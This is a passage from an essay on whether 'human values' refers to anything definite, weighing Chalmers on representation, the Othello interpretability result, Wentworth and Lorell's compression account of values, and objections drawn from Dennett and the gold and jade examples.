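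Chalmers says that most theories explain what a state represents by the information it carries, how it is used, or both. The robot's variable represents boxes on the first kind of theory because it reliably goes up when there are boxes on the shelf, and on the second because it drives behaviour directed at boxes. Use matters most for desires. Roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

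Like Newell's approach, this rule excludes the disconnected utility function and implies that the robot with the mistyped plus sign wants long trips. But the rule takes the robot's beliefs as given. If we may assign the beliefs too, many pairs of beliefs and desires again fit the same behaviour. Chalmers agrees that theories based on use often leave much undetermined.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to play the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which showed that the network carried that information. When they changed the activity that stood for a black tile on one square so that it stood for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This is evidence that the network also used the information. But a representation of the board is closer to a belief than to a goal, and Chalmers notes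 that existing research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

He says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not belong to a mind. In this sense, both the shelving robot and a person have goals. But this does not answer Searle's question, because people might have the same kind of goal as the robot and something else as well.

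Wentworth and Lorell suggest a different basis for people's values in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They think the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about what a person values. A person's values are then whatever consistent valuation most compactly describes those signals, just as the computer-generated squirgle is whatever most compactly describes the pictures on the screen. They admit that this is an empirical claim. If no consistent valuation compresses a person's reward signals well, then the sceptic is right, and that person's beliefs about their own values don't refer to anything.

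Their account allows people to be mistaken about their own values. Someone may think he values power even at some cost to others, then find that he is much more squeamish about stepping on people than he expected. If he would have been squeamish all along, only his beliefs about his values have changed. But if growing old or having children leads someone's body to give different reward signals over a long period, the values themselves have changed. A drug rush is a third case, which Wentworth and Lorell compare to a television on which half the screen turns blue. A viewer blames the television and doesn't conclude that half the squirgle has become a blue square.

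A commenter doubted this last distinction. Some people say that a drug is hacking their reward system, while others say that it is awesome and they want more. The commenter thought the difference depends on whether the idea of oneself pursuing the drug feels good or bad, not on whether the signal is reliable. Another commenter described rats that dislike very salty water until their bodies run short of salt, and then like it. We could say that the rats' values changed, or that they valued a balanced body throughout. The reply was that the right description is the one that compresses the rewards better. This is a definite rule, though it would not settle the matter if two descriptions were equally short.

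The account fits the shelving robot badly. The robot gets no reward signals and has no beliefs about its own values, so it can't discover that it cares less about minutes than it thought. The account also weakens the parallel that Wentworth drew in 2020, when he said that "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" corresponds to some unambiguous thing in the real world. He and Lorell now compare human values to a fictional character, and say that the symbols for such a character have no referent in the real world. A person's values can still be real in the sense that they compress the reward signals, but the robot's utility function is stored in its memory.

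### No programmer for human values

The main objection to Wentworth's analogy is that "the utility function I hard-coded" has a clear referent because the programmer wrote the code, whereas nobody has done anything similar to fix what "human values" refers to. So even if the robot and people both have goals, the clarity of the first phrase is no reason to expect the second to have a clear referent too.

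One reply is that evolution played the programmer's part for people. A commenter on the Harry Potter post argued that the character makes no sense without an author, and traced the authorship of a person's rewards back through the nervous system and the genome to evolution. But if Dennett is right, evolution left no record of its "purposes", and they are unsettled in exactly the cases where we would want to consult them. Evolution also doesn't settle what a person values. It favoured whatever spread genes, but a couple who decide not to have children are not mistaken about their values.

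A more promising reply is that words can refer to things nobody made. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. They pointed to samples, and "gold" came to refer to whatever the samples had in common. People could refer to their values in the same way, by pointing to examples of what they regret, protect and work for. Wentworth's account of the robot allows this, because he says the speaker's model of the world determines what the phrase is about. The programmer's act made her concept unusually precise, but concepts can get their referents in other ways.

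Pointing works only if the samples have the right kind of thing in common. The samples of gold did, but the samples that people called "jade" turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and before that discovery nothing made "jade" refer to one rather than the other. What people regret, protect and work for may likewise have one source or several. In their work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell try to say when a concept is like "gold" in this respect, but nobody has shown that human values meet their conditions.

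A defender of the analogy could also concede that "a person's values" doesn't refer to exactly one thing. Climbers can agree that they are on a mountain even though nobody can say exactly where it begins. Similarly, several descriptions of a person's values might all imply that she doesn't want her children hurt, and differ only in unusual cases. Steiner could accept this too, since he says that a machine which learns values need only land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". He and Wentworth would then disagree little about everyday cases, but they would still disagree about whether there is a right answer in a case like Ella's, where two good descriptions of one person lead to opposite predictions.

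The programmer's act fixes which lines of code she means, but arguably not what those lines are about once the robot has moved to the film studio. Dennett imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. The maker's intention doesn't determine what the object is good for afterward.
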